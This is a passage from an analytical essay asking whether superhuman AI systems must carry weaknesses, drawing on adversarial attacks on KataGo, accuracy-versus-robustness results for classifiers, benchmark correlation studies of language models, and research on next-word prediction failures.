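KataGo also has a weakness on the standard board, and this is the hardest case for anyone who rejects the no-free-lunch argument. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations in steps called *visits*. More visits make KataGo stronger, and a few thousand per move put it well above the best human players.

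In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs called *adversaries* to beat one fixed version of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's parameters. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

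The first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules used for computer Go. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another, the *cyclic adversary*, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing fix.

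| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would need over an hour for each move even on an expensive home computer.

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, although it is not good at Go and loses to human amateurs. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. Its network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo loses the ring.

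People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost any opponent. Other players have since beaten several more leading Go programs the same way.

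### How far three defences held

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits per move had won all 50 test games against the original cyclic adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the new version when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

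Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary and then a new adversary against KataGo. The other used a different type of network. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble with a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly, and estimated that it reached the level of top human players.

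| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program | not reported | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of ring. The ones that beat KataGo needed between 9% and 26% of the computing power spent on the program they attacked. Another adversary instead led the December 2023 version to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions would stop KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

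Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if no opponent can make it lose through mistakes that a competent person would reliably avoid. None of the defended programs met this standard, because they lost to attacks that even amateurs can almost always stop.

### A price of strength or a gap in training?

If KataGo could not be so strong without its weakness, removing the weakness should make it worse at ordinary Go. One result fits this prediction. At 4,096 visits, the version trained from the original KataGo through nine rounds of defence lost 66% of its games against the original. Tseng and colleagues were willing to accept some loss of strength to gain robustness. But they also trained this version under only one set of rules and without several of KataGo's usual training techniques, so the defence may not have caused the whole loss of strength. This version is also very probably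 still superhuman in ordinary play, since it won about a third of its games against the original.

KataGo's official training provides some evidence against a trade-off. In early 2024, its developers added positions from two of the new adversaries. Between December 2023 and May 2024, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%, while KataGo became stronger overall. But KataGo also had five more months of training, which could hide a small trade-off.

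A later experiment held more things fixed. For *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two ten-layer networks on the same million human games. One was fully convolutional, and the other had transformer layers in place of three convolutional ones. With equal thinking time, the mixed network won 60.9% of its games against a set of older KataGo networks, and the convolutional one won 53.6%. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the mixed network lost to the cyclic adversary 24% of the time, while the convolutional one lost 70% of the time.

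A different design of similar size was better on both counts, so the convolutional network was inside the Pareto frontier. But Ju and colleagues used the original adversary and didn't train a new one against their network. Every earlier defence failed when tested against a newly trained adversary. KataGo has since adopted transformers, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger, but we can't infer from their strength in ordinary games how they would do against a newly trained adversary.

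Self-play is a plausible explanation for the weakness. A program that plays against itself becomes very good at the positions that such games produce, and two copies with the same blind spot are unlikely to steer games towards positions that expose it. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests how a network could generalise badly from ordinary games. An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two eyes is normally safe from capture. In nearly all training games, groups with two or more eyes survive whatever is around them, so a network that miscounts and finds too many eyes in an unusual group will rate it as safe with great confidence.

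The two-stone trick fits the same explanation. The rule against repetition rarely affects the right move, and the shape the adversary uses is usually harmless in ordinary games.

Wang and colleagues found that their attack also worked occasionally, without further training, against two other superhuman programs trained in a similar way. Because the transformer program has the weakness too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play training or deep learning in general rather than from the type of network.

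Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, provide more direct evidence that self-play can fail to teach a network skills it is able to learn. They used two games for which a computer can calculate the perfect move. In one, Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a 10 × 11 grid, a standard AlphaZero-style program found a perfect move only 47% of the time when there was one. The researchers then added the perfect moves to its training without changing the self-play or the amount of search. The new version made no mistakes in 60 games, but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 randomly generated positions.

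Most of the weakness on that grid therefore didn't come from a trade-off with some other skill. The improvement was smaller in Connect Four, where the share of perfect moves rose from 79% to 85% and every game still contained at least one mistake. Nobody can calculate perfect play for the full game of Go, so developers of Go programs can't use this remedy directly.

### Average and worst-case performance

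KataGo's *average-case* performance, against the opponents it usually meets, is superhuman, but its *worst-case* performance, against the opponent it handles worst, is subhuman. Game theorists measure the worst case by a strategy's *exploitability*, the most any opponent can gain against it.

In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can both guarantee breaking even and make the most of a predictable opponent. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against everyone. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper does better, winning half the games and losing a quarter. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every game.

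The same conflict occurs in Fog of War chess, where players cannot see the whole board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a position in which the program Obscuro plays a risky tactic that wins at least half the time against anyone. Against a weak player, a quieter move would probably do better. Obscuro's designers chose safety against strong opponents over larger gains against weak ones, and the program still plays better than people. Human players face the same choice, so it doesn't necessarily make a program weaker than they are.

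The rules of Go don't force this choice between winning and being safe. Both players see everything, so a perfect player would win from every winning position against any opponent. A real program could still face a trade-off because its network and search are limited.

### The dispute over accuracy and robustness

Researchers have studied a similar question with image classifiers. A *robust* classifier still gives the right answer after small changes to an image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in a simple model, robustness can conflict with accuracy on ordinary examples. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version with numbers.

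Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature matches the class 90% of the time. There are also *d* weak features, each equal to the class times 10/√*d*, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If *d* = 10,000, the class shifts each weak feature by only 0.1, so a single one is nearly useless. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as the class almost every time.

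Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. This can move the average of the weak features from about 0.1 to about −0.1, but it can't change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that uses the average is almost always right on ordinary examples and almost never right under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time in both cases.

No classifier in this setting can be highly accurate on both ordinary and attacked examples. Inputs whose weak features point to −1 and whose strong feature points to +1 make up 10% of ordinary −1 examples and 90% of attacked +1 examples, and the classifier cannot tell the two kinds apart. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary −1 examples can answer +1 on at most a tenth of these inputs, so it is right on at most 9% of attacked +1 examples.

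The proof assumes that the attacker can make one class look like the other and that the evidence the attacker cannot change is unreliable. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.05, the average would still almost always give the right answer.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image datasets don't satisfy the first assumption. They found that images from different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If any two images from different classes differ by more than twice the largest change the attacker can make, a changed image is still closer to its own class than to any other. They conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent and attribute the losses seen in practice to current training methods.

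Even when such a classifier exists, it may be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems where perfect robustness is possible and ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, but robustness takes more data to learn. Needing more data doesn't mean the finished system must be worse at something else.

The reply about distances doesn't apply to Go, where one stone can decide whether a group survives. The toy model doesn't fit Go either. Its accurate classifier fails because the reliable evidence is open to attack, whereas a Go position contains all the information needed to find the right move, and amateurs can see the danger to the ring. KataGo's failure looks more like the problem described in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), where a system relies on a shortcut that works in its training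 environment but fails outside it.

### Whether stronger systems are more robust

More search makes KataGo stronger and slightly harder to exploit, whereas we might expect it to become easier to exploit if strength in one area required weakness in another. Increasing its search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, reduced the share of games it lost to the cyclic adversary only from 97% to 72%.

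Theory allows either result. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and is right on a fraction *A* of ordinary inputs, and a disturbance leaves its answer unchanged on a fraction *R* of them. If being right and being unchanged are independent, its accuracy under disturbance is

*AR* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *R*).

When the disturbance leaves 90% of answers unchanged (*R* = 0.9), raising accuracy without disturbance (*A*) from 90% to 99% raises accuracy under disturbance from 82% to 89%. When *R* = 0.4, the same improvement lowers it from 42% to 40%, because the disturbance changes most answers, so an answer that starts out wrong is more likely to end up right than one that starts out right. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) also concludes that extra accuracy doesn't help under disturbance if the model is badly chosen.

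*Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports earlier measurements on systems that combine text, images and sound. The models that were more accurate on clean data tended to remain more accurate when the data were imperfect, but several of them lost accuracy faster. The answer can therefore depend on whether one measures a system's accuracy on imperfect data or how quickly its accuracy falls.

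### What would show that the weakness is necessary

The Go experiments show that a system far above human level on average can still be worse than people in some situations within its domain. They also answer part of Russell's objection to Kelly, that machines could have weaknesses which don't help people in a contest, because an opponent who exploits KataGo's weakness can win the game. However, people needed a specially trained program to discover the weakness, and each known version of the attack was easy to defend against.

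One example doesn't establish the strong claim. A defender could test it further by training many Go programs with the same resources but different methods, and attacking each with new adversaries. If the programs that resisted best were always weaker at ordinary Go, that would be good evidence of a trade-off. For the strong claim to hold, this loss would also have to persist as networks, search and training grew, and be large enough to keep every program below human level somewhere.

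A single program could show that superhuman ability at Go doesn't require such weaknesses, if it played ordinary Go at KataGo's level and made no mistakes that people would avoid, even against new adversaries trained with a lot of computing power. Tseng and colleagues think such a program may be possible, although it will probably need major design changes. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so more efficient ways to find attacks would let developers train against many more. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, and defences that keep learning while an adversary looks for a weakness.

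## Whether abilities rise together across language models

Developers test language models on dozens of *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers can use the scores to look for trade-offs between many abilities at once. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, which seems to be evidence against the no-free-lunch argument. But the models differ in size, age and training, and those differences could hide a trade-off.

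### What the middle claim predicts

A *correlation* measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a group of test-takers. It is +1 if the scores rise exactly in step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in step as the other rises.

According to the middle claim, a gain at one task always costs something at another. Among models with the same overall resources, some correlations should therefore be negative, but they may be very small. Suppose that *k* equally variable abilities share a fixed budget, so that they add up to the same total in every model. A total that never changes has a variance of zero. That variance is also the sum of the abilities' own variances and all the covariances between them, so the covariances must be negative enough to cancel the variances. This requires

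average correlation = −1/(*k* − 1).

When abilities share a budget, the average correlation between them is −1 with two abilities, −0.25 with five, and −0.06 with nineteen. It weakens because, with many abilities, a gain in one takes only a little from each of the others.

The predicted trade-off applies only to language models with equal resources, because in the acquisition–allocation model, abilities that compete for resources can still correlate positively if total resources differ enough. A language model could also be weaker at a task that no benchmark covers.

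### General intelligence in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, the *positive manifold*. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying quantity, general intelligence.

*Principal component analysis* is a common way to measure the strength of the pattern. It puts all the tests on the same scale, then finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. This combination is the first principal component. Each later component accounts for as much as possible of the variation that remains. The first component is a simple estimate of the *general factor*, the single dimension that accounts for most of the variation in a set of positively correlated scores.

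If every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component accounts for a share

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. For ten tests, that is 10% if the tests are unrelated, 55% if they correlate at 0.5, and 100% if they correlate perfectly. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

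A large first component doesn't show that a single ability causes all the scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small abilities, and that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. If two tests each depend equally on 50 unrelated abilities and have 25 in common, their scores correlate at 0.5, even though no general ability exists.

### The positive manifold in language models

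Researchers who treat language models as test-takers usually find that scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than they do in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the largest of the early analyses in 2024, covering 591 models and twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

Two analyses from 2026 used scores collected by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) included 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a snapshot from July 2026 and counted *configurations*, so a model appears more than once if it has several settings for how much it reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a weaker general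 dimension in a similar analysis, published in its post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Analysis | Test-takers | Benchmarks | Share of variation on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

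The percentages are not strictly comparable. Some come from principal component analysis and others from factor analysis, a related method that separates the variation tests share from the variation specific to each test. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from the available ones. Its figure may be lower partly because its benchmarks are more varied, including tests of understanding videos and operating a computer.

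The correlations are almost as strong between different kinds of tests as between similar ones. Epoch AI sorted more than a dozen benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, and compared how they ranked the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

Krakauer found positive correlations, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96, for all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks. (He also attributes the 28 pairs to a set of six benchmarks, but six make only 15 pairs.) In the set of six, the correlation between a coding benchmark and a difficult knowledge benchmark was only 0.04, so some abilities may be nearly unrelated.

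Zhu tested how well a single number predicts a model's benchmark scores by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the rest. For four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models. Summarising the other scores with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, which were less accurate overall. One number captures most of the differences between these models, but it may miss some real differences in their abilities.

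### Do models with equal resources show the same pattern?

Newer language models are usually trained with better methods and more computing power, so they tend to beat older ones at almost everything. That alone can produce strong positive correlations between abilities in a sample that covers several years.

Two of the analyses tried to remove the effect of time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. All ten correlations among his five benchmarks remained positive, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

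Release date is a rough measure of resources, because two companies can release very different models in the same month. The number of parameters is a more direct measure, though many companies no longer publish it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared the scores of open models of known size on 19 tasks, such as following a series of swaps between objects or spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then removed the part of each score that size predicts. The average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs had slightly negative correlations.

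A standard formula shows roughly how this works. If two tasks correlate at *r* with each other and each correlates at *s* with size, the correlation that remains after removing size is

(*r* − *s*²) / (1 − *s*²).

With *r* = 0.64 and *s* = 0.55, the result is (0.64 − 0.3025) / (1 − 0.3025) = 0.48. Size would account for the whole correlation if each task correlated with size at 0.8.

Of these analyses, Kearns's comes closest to testing the middle claim, and its result does not support that claim. If all the models had the same strict budget to divide among the 19 abilities, the average correlation would be about −0.06. But models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text, so their budgets may still differ. The slightly negative correlations might reflect trade-offs between particular tasks, chance, or an imperfect adjustment for size.

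Kearns suspects that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size. His analysis gives mixed support. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that explained 72% of the common variation, and a version that included size produced two large factors that explained 41% and 36%. But that version also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and limits at the top of the scale. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, he got almost the same two factors, so most of the change came from the rescaling.

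The number of factors a study finds depends heavily on which tests it uses and how it decides that a factor is real. Zhu notes that two earlier studies, which differed in both, found three factors in 29 models and eight factors in 60 models. Finding only a few factors is therefore weak evidence that language models have only a few separate abilities.

Models also share much of their training data, since most developers collect text from the internet. A developer who collects more of it may improve a model's knowledge of law, chemistry and programming at once. If benchmark questions and answers appear online, later models may have been trained on more of them, which can raise many scores without a matching gain in ability. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they work to raise their models' scores on all of them. Psychologists face this problem less,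 because few people spend years preparing for every test in a study.

These explanations don't rule out trade-offs in abilities that nobody measures. If each new generation of models got better at twenty popular benchmarks and worse at a task that no one had tested, the published scores would show a perfect positive manifold even though the middle claim was true.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found one possible trade-off in the published scores. They analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and separated a general factor from the ability specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose strongly with model size. Models trained to follow instructions scored 1.82 points higher than otherwise similar models on the factor specific to instruction-following, but 1.03 points lower on one specific to "soft" reasoning and 0.22 points lower on the general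 factor. Soft reasoning is more flexible than the kind used to solve equations.

Hardy and colleagues describe this as a potential trade-off. Their estimate for soft reasoning was much less stable than their estimate for instruction-following, with reliabilities of 0.47 and 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Many of the 4,000 models are also modified copies of a few originals, and developers who train models to follow instructions may differ in other ways from those who don't. Experiments that retrain a single model, like those on the safety tax, avoid these problems because the model's size stays the same. Those experiments did find losses, but better training methods removed much of the loss.

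### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and then weakened as companies released models trained to reason at length. He divided the models into four periods and analysed their scores on the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
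|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence that newer models are more specialised, because the last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated, because a single line can fit four points fairly well by chance. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which left less variation for a general factor to explain.

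When Krakauer analysed the newest models together with all the earlier ones, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variation. Zhu's figure of 79.4% also comes from a time when reasoning models were common. Because it uses different benchmarks, we can't tell from it whether the general factor has weakened slightly, but it makes a collapse unlikely.

Krakauer also finds evidence for specialisation by removing the first component and examining what remains of the scores. For five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets negative correlations that recur from one period to the next as a real trade-off beneath the general factor.

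The average correlation is negative almost entirely because of the arithmetic. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders must then add up to roughly zero, just as abilities with a fixed budget always add up to the same total. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be close to −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, even if the abilities never competed.

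The remaining correlations can still show which benchmarks are related. The correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. So a model that does better at competition mathematics than its overall score predicts tends to do better than predicted at graduate-level science too. A model can have these relative strengths without being worse than other models at anything.

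### "Claudiness" and the source of general capability

Epoch AI's second component also shows relative strengths. It gives positive weights to tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, and negative weights to some vision tests and very difficult mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models with the lowest values all came from OpenAI and included GPT-5. The models at both ends date from 2024 and 2025. The component's statistical significance was borderline.

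The negative weights don't show that agent training made Claude worse at mathematics. Principal component analysis requires each component to be at right angles to the others, and the first component has only positive weights, so the second must have some negative weights whatever the scores are. If model A scores 80 on agent tasks and 70 on mathematics, while model B scores 50 and 60, model A is better at both. But its lead is much larger on agent tasks, so it would probably have a higher "Claudiness" than model B.

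Two models do sometimes swap ranks. Haznitrama and colleagues tested several models on puzzles that require finding the rule behind a grid of symbols. When the models chose from eight answers, Grok 4 Fast scored 69% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When they had to write the answer themselves, Grok 4 Fast dropped to 55.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. The underlying puzzles were the same, so changing only the answer format can change how models rank on a benchmark.

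Epoch AI uses the second component to ask why general capability exists, and describes two possible answers. If general capability is *deep*, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving it makes models better at everything. If it is *contingent*, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay to develop all of them. This resembles the disagreement between Spearman and Thomson, except that in the contingent case the companies' plans are a common source of the abilities.

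AlphaGo became superhuman at Go without becoming able to do anything else. But early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Epoch AI considers "Claudiness" weak evidence for the contingent answer. Anthropic concentrated on programming and agent tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further work. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one general ability were enough for all of them. This evidence is also inconclusive, because practice in one industry might improve performance in many others.

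Neither answer supports the strong claim. If general capability is deep, progress in one domain brings progress in others. If it is contingent, then as Epoch AI puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Those improvements take money, data and computing power, but they don't necessarily weaken another ability. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit in principle to covering more tasks this way, though it expects broad progress to continue only as long as investment does.

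It suggests testing the two answers with an unusual benchmark that developers have not prepared for. If general capability is deep, the models with the best overall scores should do best on it too. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the well-known benchmarks may make models look less general than they are.

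### Why correlations between models can't settle the strong claim

The strong claim compares models with people, while a correlation between benchmarks compares models only with one another. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on one test and 10, 20 and 30 on another, and the best people score 50 on both. The correlation is +1, but every model is superhuman on the first test and subhuman on the second. Adding 50 points to each model's second score leaves the correlation at +1 but makes every model superhuman on both tests.

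A negative correlation is no better evidence, since two abilities can trade off against each other while both stay above human level.

Language models show considerable *jaggedness*, meaning that their abilities are uneven across tasks that look similarly hard to people. A model might answer a difficult chemistry question and then miscount the objects in a picture. If all models share that weakness, they all score lower on the counting test. Correlations between tests don't depend on the average score on each test, so a shared weakness can be severe without affecting them.

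Language models seem to share many strengths and weaknesses. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used a set of about 19,500 questions to estimate the abilities of six AI systems. They rated how much each question demands of abilities such as memory for facts, planning and understanding other people, then used each system's right and wrong answers to infer its level on eight dimensions. These levels varied more between dimensions than between model families, which suggests that the systems have similarly uneven abilities even though companies built them separately.

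Such a profile doesn't show which abilities are below human level. Prunty and colleagues warn that levels are not equivalent across dimensions, so part of the unevenness could come from how they set the scales. They hope to profile people in the same way, which would allow a direct comparison.

### Comparing models with people on the same tests

Haznitrama and colleagues tested 9 to 11 people on each task. In one task, tokens are hidden in boxes, and the test-taker opens one box at a time, trying not to open any that can no longer contain a token. Out of a perfect score of 1, people averaged 0.90 when they had to remember their earlier moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures.

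The pictures seem to have been the main problem. In one version of the test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 when it also received a text description of the same boxes. The description added no new information but was easier for the model to use. Across the study's three kinds of test, the best models matched or exceeded the people on text but scored lower and less consistently with pictures. A weakness that looks like poor memory or planning may therefore come from the way a model receives information.

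The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were harder for people and which were harder for models. Eight of the ten models showed no similarity to the human pattern or tended towards the opposite one, doing relatively better where people struggled. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had patterns that correlated with the human one at 0.72 and 0.79, about as closely as people's patterns correlated with each other. Two models and eleven people are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that models become less like people as they get stronger.

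An extended version of Epoch AI's capability index, fitted at the end of August 2026, allows a broader comparison. The original index places every model on a single scale. This works badly once people are included, because a single scale can't rank people above models on one test and below them on another. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

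The extended index has four scales and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It estimates a test-taker's chance of success from a weighted sum of four abilities, with different weights for each benchmark. The human comparisons on three of the scales are informative:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models had probably passed every human group. On one set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. The scale rewards wide knowledge, however, and doesn't measure the ability to do original research.
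- On agent tasks, the best models were about level with skilled people who are not specialists in the task.
- On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts.

The remaining scale covers older question-answering benchmarks. People appear to be ahead there, but nobody had run those benchmarks on the newest models.

The estimates are uncertain because the average test-taker had scores on only 6% of the benchmarks. Getting a stable result requires assuming that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that each new model in a series is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

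The main result still fits the strong claim better than any correlation between benchmarks does, because the same systems did better than experts in one area and worse in another. But under the strong claim such a weakness must persist, and results from a single point in time can't show that. The best models were improving on both abstract puzzles and science. If the recent trend continued, they would match experts on the puzzles in 2027 and the top human performers in 2028, although according to the analysis the dates could be much later. A trade-off between the two abilities would have to become much stronger to stop this progress.

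## Whether one mechanism explains the strengths and weaknesses of language models

The common-cause claim needs no limited budget, because it traces a model's weaknesses to the same mechanism as its strengths.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say that a model's strengths and weaknesses have one cause can mean different things.

- *Common origin*: a single training process produced everything the model does.
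- *Common predictor*: a single mechanism predicts which tasks the model will do well and which it will do badly.
- *Inseparability*: nobody can remove the weakness without losing the strength.

The strengths and weaknesses of language models do have a common origin, but we can infer almost nothing from this about whether the strengths require the weaknesses. A student's good French and bad chemistry may both come from the same school, but chemistry lessons would not make the student's French worse.

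The claim that a single factor predicts both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models is more useful because it could turn out to be false. Even if it is true, it doesn't imply that fixing a weakness would reduce a strength. Similarly, a rainfall map predicts which fields will be green and which will be brown, but a farmer can still water a brown field without drying out the green ones.

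The common-cause claim, as used so far, is specifically that a strength and a weakness are inseparable. The test is to change the system so that the weakness goes away, then measure the strength again. If the strength remains, the claim is false for that pair. Failing to remove the weakness while keeping the strength proves much less, since another change might have worked.

How the weakness was removed also matters. If further training removed it, the model's own mechanism can work without that weakness. If a tool such as a calculator removed it, the model may be as weak as before on its own, although the system people use is not.

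Three candidates for the mechanism are next-word prediction, generalising beyond the data, and uneven training.

### Next-word prediction

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token (roughly, the next word) in text from the internet. Because that text contains examples of so many tasks, a model learns to summarise, translate and add as a by-product. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that the same training also leaves characteristic weaknesses. They compare these weaknesses to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

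They derive their predictions from Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output, given its input, is in effect looking for the output that maximises

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a task with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second shouldn't matter. But a real model estimates the first factor imprecisely, so how common an output is can still influence the answer.

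One of GPT-4's mistakes shows how this works. The coded message was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose that, from the code alone, the model gave "chanted" odds of 9 to 1 over "changed", but that "changed" was 20 times as likely in such a sentence. The combined odds would then be 20 to 9 for "changed", so the model would choose the wrong word.

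McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would depend on the probability of the output, on how common the task is, and to a lesser extent on the probability of the input. They tested five models on eleven tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
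| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

The cipher in these tests replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which internet forums use to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder, but it is more than 100 times rarer online. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. When the models counted words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are common in text.

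These results are good evidence for a common predictor, because the researchers predicted where the models would fail, and several failures would surprise anyone who thought of the models as people. They are weaker evidence that next-word prediction in particular is the cause. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks.

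The results also don't show that the strength and the weakness are inseparable, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that they are. They say only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. Their formula shows how the weakness could go away. If the model in the cipher example decoded the text more precisely, favouring "chanted" by 99 to 1, the products would be 99 for "chanted" and 20 for "changed", so the model would choose the right word. It would still treat "changed" as the more likely word in most sentences, so it would predict text just as well.

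### What reasoning training changed

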